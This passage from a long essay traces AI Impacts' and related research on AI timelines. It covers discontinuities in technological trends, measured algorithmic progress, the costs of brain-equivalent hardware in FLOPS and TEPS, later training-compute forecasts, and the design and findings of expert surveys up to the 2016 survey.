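| 1987 | New ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

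In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected further checking to correct many details but said she would be surprised if the list of robust cases gained or lost more than three entries.

Several of these achievements were less useful than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles up, compared with about one mile for the previous record, but it was inaccurate and was meant mainly to frighten people. Gunmakers may have been able to build something similar much earlier but seen no reason to. The 1858 cable worked for about a month, and so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

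The wider set of jumps, including the less clear ones, shows the same tendency. Sixteen of the trends measured a product feature that is desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closest to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

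Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it is correct, someone who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress.

### From past technologies to AI

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which AI Impacts wrote before it had finished the investigation, argues that large jumps are very rare in technology and that AI should be expected to behave like other technologies unless there is evidence to the contrary. It finds the reasons people have offered for treating AI as an exception unconvincing. AI Impacts therefore saw no good reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology in general, though it considered the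 question open.

AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote this. The finished investigation found many more, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Their frequency depends on whether one counts years or progress. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, so a jump in any particular year looks very unlikely. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Someone estimating the chance that AI will pass human level during a jump should start closer to 14% than 0.1%, and then lower the estimate because AI Impacts had chosen trends that were likely to contain jumps.

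Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a sudden thousandfold improvement is only about ten years ahead of trend. A "large" discontinuity, of 100 years, would need an improvement by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. An advance in AI could therefore change the world and still barely count as a discontinuity by this method.

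People who think AI resembles nuclear weapons are more likely to expect a sudden jump than those who think it resembles ordinary software. Grace's approach was to ask for the theory behind the comparison and test it. For example, if AI is expected to jump because it depends on one simple algorithm, one can check whether algorithms tend to improve suddenly. Two of the ten large cases came from discoveries in basic science, but the eight technical measures in the collection, such as particle energy in accelerators, were not especially prone to jumps.

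The investigation included only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at labelling images in 2012 set off much of the later interest in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a trend based on just two years of earlier results. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, quotes an AI Impacts project list that described Go-playing programs as a particularly important case to check, but they are not among the finished cases. Both AI trends end before the rise of large language models, so they are a poor guide to recent progress.

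AI Impacts collected eleven arguments that AI might be an exception to gradual technological progress. One is that human brains differ little from those of other apes, yet people have been vastly more successful. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for abilities such as science, so a steady effort to produce those abilities might progress more smoothly. People may also owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than individual intelligence.

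Copying a human-level system would magnify a jump that had already happened for some other reason, but would not cause one. This is an objection to another argument for a jump, which is that the makers of the first such system could quickly run a huge number of copies. All software can be copied this way. A new audio player can reach millions of machines at once without causing a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse player on each of them.

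AI Impacts was less sure how to answer the argument from uneven skills. A machine has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A car that is safe enough to drive itself might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers did with satellite navigation. It admitted that this doesn't always work, since there is no way to give a human driver a computer's speed.

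Steady progress can have abrupt results. Boats might improve gradually for centuries before they can reach the next island. AI Impacts argued that if a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets travelled at 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed might then jump, but value for money would not. The nuclear figures fit this account, as do the few small jumps in measures of what a product is for. However, the argument requires that people foresee the threshold and can reach it by spending more.

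The history of flight supports the objection better. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. Grace calculated that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. When an aeroplane first crossed non-stop, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, because a missile without power for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to get that far. Someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump, but not someone tracking Atlantic crossing times. For AI, this means warning signs may exist but not show up in the measure people are watching.

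Even if the whole argument is right, it does not show that people will have much time. AI Impacts acknowledged that AI systems which improve AI research might make progress faster and faster without any single step being a jump, but replied that such feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. It said it would change its mind if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. The later essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts that confidence in a jump should have fallen, but argues that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments support fast, continuous progress just as well.

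More recent work has moved towards measuring this kind of acceleration. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) looks for growth whose rate is itself accelerating. This is a demanding test, because even a quantity that follows *t* · e^(*kt*), which exceeds the exponential e^(*kt*) after the first unit of time, does not meet it. Its growth rate is *k* + 1/*t*, which falls over time. The paper allows that the acceleration it detects may coincide with sudden transitions. This fits Grace's observation that jumps and changes of pace usually occur together, but it also means that finding such acceleration in AI would not settle whether progress had been continuous.

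## Measured trends in hardware, brains and algorithms

Grace was measuring technological trends before AI Impacts existed. On 2 August 2013, MIRI released her report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, on how fast algorithms improve, meaning how much more they achieve on the same computer. The question came out of the debate about takeoff speed. Grace (2013) reasoned that if algorithms reliably double in performance every six months to five years, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, might take about as long. She added that past rates might be a poor guide, because machines smarter than people would be better researchers and would probably attract far more money.

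She called the report a collection of first glances. She picked areas where improvement was easy to measure, gathered figures others had already published, and explained what was wrong with them. AI Impacts later worked in much the same way. She thanked Christiano, among others, for ideas.

### Separating software from hardware

A chess program from 2010 beats one from 1990 partly because the software is better and partly because it runs on a faster machine. Where someone had run old and new programs on the same computer, Grace could attribute the whole difference to software. Elsewhere she subtracted roughly what faster hardware should have contributed from the total improvement, usually assuming that people had used the best machines of the day.

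Her main finding was that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. For example, if hardware became 100 times faster (two factors of ten), better algorithms would add one or two more factors of ten, and programs would run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster overall. Someone who projected only the hardware would miss between a third and a half of those factors of ten.

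| Domain | Improvement Grace found | Hardware's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 12–29% less time per year | Little, as the machines hardly changed |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in speed | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
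| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled every year | None, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

(Chess and Go together make up one of the six domains.)

The best data came from a competition for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Such a program has to work out whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. The organisers ran the entries on standard machines and published the times, which gave Grace 190,074 measurements from 2007, 2009 and 2011. She compared the fastest times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that had appeared in two consecutive contests. The later time was 35% shorter on average, or 19% a year. The improvement was 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. The organisers changed their machines in 2011, but Grace thought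 this probably explained only a small part of the difference.

In her summary, she puts the yearly gain in SAT at 5–15%, lower than most of the figures in her tables. Those figures work out at 19% for the industrial and handcrafted problems, and at 12% or 29% for randomly generated ones, depending on whether she compared the easier or the harder part of each set.

The choice of problems made a much bigger difference. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva had compiled a list of SAT problems to show how much the programs had improved. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of more than 16,000 times, on hardware that Grace could not identify. She therefore trusted competitions more than histories, and problems chosen in advance more than ones people picked after seeing the results. Similar doubts apply to the figures for physics simulations, which came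 from a document arguing for more funding for such work, and to mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers), which had attracted attention because it was improving so fast.

In chess, it was uncertain how much progress came from hardware and how much from software. A 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn implied that faster hardware explained essentially all of the programs' improvement from 1978 to 1989. Grace found this implausible. On equal hardware, the best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of the same program, so software had mattered in recent years.

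She also warned that whether progress is speeding up depends on what one measures. As chess programs get faster, the number of positions they examine grows exponentially while their ratings rise linearly. In translation, a gain of one percentage point may matter far more to users when accuracy is already 90% than when it is 30%. Developers also tend to improve whatever people measure, so she expected progress on clear benchmarks to overstate progress on what people care about.

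The method was least suited to machine learning, the domain closest to today's AI. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that most language and vision software tended to reach a plateau well below human ability. Roger Moore, who studies speech technology, thought that error rates in transcribing conversation were levelling off at 20% to 50%. Performance later improved beyond both plateaus. Grace included an early sign of faster progress, an email in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun described how AlexNet had cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest to 15% when everyone else was at 25%. LeCun credited an old method, a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, and eight months of trying out tricks. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from software and how much from hardware. When AI Impacts put the findings on its own site, it noted that it had not updated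 them since 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster since.

Grace's domains may have been unusual. In a much larger study, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used textbooks and research papers to trace whole families of algorithms. For very large problems, they found that 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, but many others had barely improved. In a later brief, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) listed Grace's report among earlier research on particular algorithms and criticized claims about algorithmic progress for often relying on inadequate data or a narrow set of problems. Her ratio is therefore best read as describing some conspicuous successes. Her observation that these domains mostly improved in small steps agrees with what AI Impacts later found for most technologies.

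### The price of a brain's worth of computing

Forecasters had more often tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive from hardware alone. They estimated how much computing the brain does, found the price of a machine with the same capacity, and projected that price forward until it was low enough for someone to pay. The usual unit is FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

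Grace (2015) wrote in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* that the brain might use only simple algorithms, in which case anyone with enough hardware could soon build human-level AI. Or it might depend on algorithms so good that no affordable amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. Most possibilities lie between these extremes, so she thought human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive when hardware matched the brain's computing power, but she did not treat this as a prediction of the date.

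AI Impacts had just estimated that one FLOPS cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour and that this price fell by a factor of ten roughly every four years. Grace applied these figures to existing estimates of the brain's computing power. Her threshold was the cost of a human worker at $100 an hour.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | About 2009 |
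| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within cells | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses slightly different prices and gives a range from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. The range is so wide mostly because the estimates measure different things. Moravec worked out how much computing a robot needs to do what the retina does and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Kurzweil also estimated the computing needed to reproduce what the brain does, by whatever method. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to simulate a brain in detail, and each extra level of biological detail multiplies the cost. Nobody knew which details a machine needs in order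 to think, and better measurements of computer prices could not help much with that.

On a steep trend, though, even enormous errors amount to a limited number of years. At a factor of ten every four years, the whole range covers about 46 years. Grace called it a "half-century long haze" and pointed out that the world had already entered it. If Moravec was right, hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, and nothing had happened. She thought that people who were certain they had passed this point could rule out the idea that only hardware matters, and might then expect human-level AI later than before.

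The predicted date also depends on what buyers would pay. Moravec expected human-like machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Until then, he thought, people would use such computers on problems that no human could solve. Grace thought someone would build a human-like machine by the time it cost $1 million, because a machine that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker is worth about that much. The difference between these two prices moves the predicted date by twelve years.

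The assumption about falling prices mattered even more. In *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017), AI Impacts found that the price of computing on the cheapest hardware was falling by a factor of ten only every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, a gap that would have taken 12 years to close at the old rate would take 30 to 48 years.

### Measuring communication instead

In May 2015 Grace and Christiano added a different measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS). *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) explained that TEPS measures how fast information can move around inside a computer. In the test, a computer builds a very large random network, picks 64 starting points, and searches outwards from each until it has followed every connection it can reach. Its score is the number of connections it follows per second. The arithmetic is trivial, but the data are scattered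 across the machine, so a computer with fast processors and slow links between them does badly.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives several reasons to think that communication may limit brains and computers more than arithmetic does. As a computer gets larger, the number of connections it needs grows faster than the number of processors, and the brain resembles a very large computer. AI Impacts estimated that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy on communication, and perhaps much more. Nerve fibres also seem to make up a substantial part of its mass. Brains would probably not have evolved to devote so much energy and mass to communication if it were unimportant.

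Communication in the brain is also easier to measure than computation. Nerve impulses, or spikes, carry most long-distance signals, and researchers can count them without knowing what the brain is computing. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by the average number of spikes that pass through each one per second:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

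The human brain's estimated performance is 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The uncertainty comes mostly from the firing rate, for which estimates vary by a factor of 20, compared with less than two for the number of synapses. Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the fastest computer on the TEPS test at the time and reached about 23 trillion. On this measure, its performance was between about a thirtieth of a brain's and slightly more than a brain's.

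AI Impacts put the price at about $0.26 an hour for a billion TEPS, including energy. The brain needs 18,000 to 640,000 times as much, so

18,000 × $0.26 ≈ $4,700 an hour, and 640,000 × $0.26 ≈ $170,000 an hour.

Renting a brain's worth of communication would therefore have cost at least 47 times as much as a $100-an-hour worker. Supercomputers already cost around $2,000 to $40,000 an hour to run, so the low estimate of $4,700 an hour was within what institutions paid for computing. If the price fell by a factor of ten every four years, it would reach $100 an hour after 4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years at the low end and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years at the high end, or between about 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts was fairly unsure of that rate because it had inferred it from the relationship between TEPS and FLOPS rather than from a long record of TEPS prices.

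The top of the TEPS range is only about 36 times the bottom, compared with 350 billion times for the FLOPS range. The TEPS range is narrower mostly because AI Impacts counted only signals between neurons. This excluded the possibility that a machine must also reproduce what happens inside each cell, which is what makes the FLOPS range so wide. AI Impacts also assumed that following one connection in a computer does the same job as one spike in the brain. One of the page's authors expected this to be wrong by less than a factor of two, but they had not investigated it. A neuron also has several thousand connections, while each point in the test network has about 32, but AI Impacts thought that the total number of connections mattered much more than their distribution.

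AI Impacts later used the TEPS result to estimate the brain's FLOPS, and got 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶, just above Kurzweil's figure. It warned that this range did not include its uncertainty about the method's reliability. TEPS was useful as a fairly independent check because Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom had all counted computations, and AI Impacts knew of no earlier estimate based on communication.

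### Objections to the hardware argument

The Open Philanthropy Project decided to place "very little weight" on such projections. Muehlhauser explained why in a section that he substantially rewrote in April 2016. He objected that this particular trend might have little to do with when AI arrives. He had no objection to using trends in general, and cited a large review of past technology forecasts which found that extrapolating measured trends usually worked better than asking experts.

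He wrote that estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude and that brains do not work much like computers. Good algorithms can make up for weak hardware and vice versa, so no fixed amount of hardware corresponds to human-level performance. Most AI scientists he had spoken to shared his view that software would be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy in the wild and cooperated with others to build a home. Some forecasters added years to allow for the difficulty of software, but every such allowance he had seen appeared to be based on intuition.

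Grace had already accepted much of this. She had written that hardware and software probably both matter, and she treated the arrival of hardware with computing power comparable to the brain's as a period of higher risk. That claim is weaker than the one Muehlhauser was criticising and survives most of his objections. But it is also much less useful, because it gives a planner little to act on if the risky period lasts half a century and nobody knows how much higher the risk is.

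Software progress could in principle supply what was missing, and Muehlhauser named Grace's 2013 report as one of the few studies that had measured it. But to get a date from the rate of progress, a forecaster would also need to know how far current software was from matching the brain's efficiency, and no one had measured that.

Armstrong and Sotala had made a related objection in 2012, using their distinction between grind and insight. They thought grind was fairly predictable even in creative work, since video-game studios often announce release dates that are too early, but rarely ridiculous ones. Moore's law is an extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve. Forecasters who argued what they called "Moore's law hence AI" were treating the whole problem as grind, which is only valid if they show that AI needs no new ideas. In their view, forecasters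 often left out that step, with few exceptions. One was forecasts of whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer.

Their example of insight, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. Its age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent. AI looked even harder to predict because nobody could say which insights it was missing, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove.

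### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof came 14 years later, with the help of AI. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. That week, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By October, an AI had proved a weaker version, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

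On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it.

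Armstrong and Sotala were right that the date would be hard to predict. The successful proof came only 102 days after Anthropic reported a failed attempt, and the problem's great age was no sign that a proof was near.

The proof fits their distinction less well, because the way it came about looks a good deal like grind. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* account in which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude's work over months, and notes that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. If machines can search for ideas on this scale, spending more on computing may lead to discoveries sooner, and hardware and budgets become more relevant to problems that seemed to depend on insight alone.

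This is one case, in a field where a computer can check whether an answer is right. It is also too early to say how much of the proof is new ideas and how much is sheer labour. Torres reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the code.

### From running a brain to training a model

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when people could afford to run a machine as powerful as a brain. By 2020, AI developers were training large neural networks, and training one takes far more computing than running it for an hour. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the brain's computing power as one input to a calculation of training costs, as Coefficient Giving's *How much computational power it takes to match the human brain* explains.

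For the full report, published by Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method used communication in the brain as evidence about its computing capacity, as AI Impacts had done with TEPS. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

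At the price Grace used in 2015, 10¹⁵ FLOPS cost $100 an hour. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, brain-sized hardware became competitive with her $100-an-hour worker that year. Human-level AI did not arrive then, which counts against the simplest form of the hardware argument. Hardware could still matter, because someone also had to find the software or pay to train it.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate in her draft report on "biological anchors", one of the most influential timeline forecasts of the period. She compared the computing needed to train a transformative AI system with several biological quantities, such as the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, or that done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Her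 median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. She based her projection for algorithms partly on Christiano's summary of the rates in Grace's 2013 report and partly on newer measurements of neural networks, but assumed somewhat slower progress.

Critics objected that researchers did not yet know how to build such a system at any price. One reply was that learning how is a kind of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had already included, because enough computing could in theory make even very crude methods work. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Moore's Law*, mocked this reply with a story about a Victorian scientist who predicts space travel from the growth of ships. The scientist explains that one could in principle stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it into space, so all that remains is to make ships more efficient. The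 joke is a fair warning that a trend in efficiency may not cover the invention of a different kind of machine. Yudkowsky made a subtler argument in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote that AI would use computing so differently from brains or evolution that the amounts they use are almost no help in predicting when it will arrive.

The earlier disagreement over arithmetic and communication also came back. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes put the brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic spikes per second, near the lower part of AI Impacts' range. He argued that 10¹⁴ FLOPS, about the speed of a single gaming graphics card, was a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI would need. A commenter replied that the card reaches this speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's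 signals are sparse. A machine that has to fetch scattered data for each signal would run far more slowly. Grace and Christiano had given the same reason for measuring TEPS.

### Measuring AI progress directly

Large language models made it possible to measure the efficiency of AI without comparing it to a brain or to SAT programs. Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, does much of this work. It tracks the computing used to train models, the price of hardware and the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given result halves in less than five months.

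The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, about a 750-fold drop.

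AI Impacts assumed in 2015 that hardware prices fall by a factor of ten every four years, or about 1.8 a year. A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms is about three times as large on a logarithmic scale. Grace had found that software gains in six domains were between 50% and 100% as large as hardware gains, so software now seems to contribute a much larger share of progress in AI than it did in those domains. The share is even larger if hardware prices are still falling at the slower rate that AI Impacts reported in 2017.

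Her warnings about measurement still apply to the newer figures. Developers compete on well-known benchmarks, so efficiency may improve faster on these than on ordinary work. The 13-fold figure also combines cheaper hardware, better algorithms and changes in companies' pricing, so it does not measure how much each contributed.

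## Expert surveys and the road to 2016

Trends in hardware and algorithms do not show how much progress human-level AI requires. People who work on AI might have a better idea, and researchers had been surveying them since 1972. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists twelve surveys, counting each of the four groups in one FHI poll separately. In seven, participants gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the medians all fell between 2035 and 2050.

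The organisers had asked about different kinds of machines, and several had surveyed people from the same small circle, so their results are weaker evidence of agreement among experts than they seem.

| Survey | People | What they dated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | A computing system with adult human intelligence | 50 years away |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years away |
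| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 35 | "Human-level machine intelligence" | 2050 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 | Matching people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| Hanson, from 2012 | About 10 | Human-level ability in their own subfield | Over 200 years away (implied) |

### The surveys AI Impacts collected

Donald Michie published his poll in 1973 as little more than a graph. He had polled people at a lecture series in London, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprinted the results and labelled the five figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62. They are probably numbers of people, since 17 and 19 out of 62 match the two groups of just under a third that AI Impacts describes. Michie also asked about the risk that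 intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

At the AI@50 conference, which marked fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting, the audience used wireless handsets to vote on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 thought it would take more than fifty years and another 50 chose "never", so the date of 2056 that AI Impacts recorded for this group is only a lower limit. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. On that question 14% chose "never", compared with 41% on the first, although the two achievements sound rather similar.

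At the AGI-09 conference, 21 people filled in paper forms that were not anonymous. Their median estimates were 2030 for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI Impacts used the Turing test date for "human-level" AI, but someone else could have chosen either of the others. Kruel's question left out most of what people do for a living, so the machines his interviewees had in mind might arrive well before machines that could do everything.

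Over several years, Hanson informally asked about ten AI specialists how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Nearly all said less than 10%. At 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take 200 years, and only one of the six people who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. AI Impacts thought this method might be better than asking for dates, because it relied on what the specialists had seen. But estimating that fraction also requires an idea of how far the subfield still has to go.

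### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

FHI's main survey was larger and better documented. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to answer a short online questionnaire, and 170 replied. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI, a machine able to carry out most human professions, would exist.

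| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

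The overall median of 2040 matches only the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies; the other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. More than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most-cited authors counted as leading experts in AI. AI Impacts mistakenly listed 2022, 2040 and 2075 for those 29 authors. Those dates are the medians for all 170 people, and they make the 29 look ten years more optimistic than they were.

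Müller and Bostrom had coined a new term because people associated phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" with particular camps. They later admitted that they should have explained the word "most" in the term's definition. It could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could drive, serve customers and do office work might meet the second description long before the first.

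They also left answers of "never" out of their averages. Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% date, but 28 (about one in six) gave it for the 90% date. If those 28 answers are counted as later than any date given, the 90% median moves well beyond 2075.

Some people refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether sceptics were staying away, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied. Only three answered, and their answers gave no sign of this, but three were too few to settle the question.

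### From open questions to a questionnaire

In June 2015 Grace ended her summary of these predictions with a list of seven things she wanted to know. The first was when experts think human-level AI will arrive, once someone has checked fairly thoroughly that they mean the same thing by it. Some people she had talked to thought it had to be conscious or write poetry, while others thought it only had to do a person's work for less money. She also wanted to know why Hanson's results conflicted with everyone else's, which disagreements among AI researchers led to their different dates, and how people arrived at their dates.

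The survey she and her colleagues ran the following year seems designed to address that list. They wrote a stricter definition of HLMI and asked about nearly the same event in a second way, to see whether the answers agreed. They repeated Hanson's questions with a much larger group. They also asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, and why. More than half guessed "not much", although the dates they gave varied very widely.

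The plan omitted two of her questions. One was how reliable predictions of other new technologies had been, which a survey could not answer. The other was why AGI researchers were so much more optimistic than their colleagues. To study that, she would have needed to survey them separately, but she chose a group in which they were a small minority.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists five authors: Grace (FHI and AI Impacts), John Salvatier (AI Impacts), Owain Evans (FHI), Allan Dafoe (FHI and Yale) and Baobao Zhang (Yale). FHI, the Future of Life Institute (which had given AI Impacts its main grant in 2015) and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the work.

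In May and June 2016 the survey team wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine-learning research. Of these 1,634 people, 352 (21%) replied. People did not have to be interested in the future of AI to be on the list, so the survey avoided one of the main faults of the earlier polls. Its scale did limit its depth. The opening page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, said the survey would take about 12 minutes and asked for respondents' "current best guesses". Grace had suspected in 2015 that most published predictions were gut reactions, and this survey was bound to collect more of them.

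Under the new definition, HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) adds that respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what anyone would adopt. This standard is much more demanding than doing most professions as well as a typical person, so it should produce later predicted dates.

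A smaller group answered questions about jobs instead. They estimated when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Finally, they estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

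Much of the 2016 survey came from FHI. Grace and her colleagues reused the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the request for dates by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and a question about how soon machines would go from human level to far beyond it. They also kept the scale for AI's long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. Hanson, an FHI research associate, supplied the questions about past progress.

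MIRI's influence is less direct. The survey included a question about the intelligence explosion, an argument MIRI had spent years on. It also followed all four pieces of advice in Muehlhauser's 2013 post, and its milestones served as the signposts he recommended.

The list of people, the stricter definition, the questions about jobs and the 32 milestones were new. The milestones were narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a poker championship, and each person predicted dates for four of them, chosen at random. Randomly assigning different wordings was probably the most useful innovation, because it showed how much the wording affected the answers.

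### How the wording moves the answer

Half of the participants named the years in which the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would have happened by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In principle these are two ways of describing the same belief, so someone who expects the chance to reach 50% in 40 years should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 40 years.

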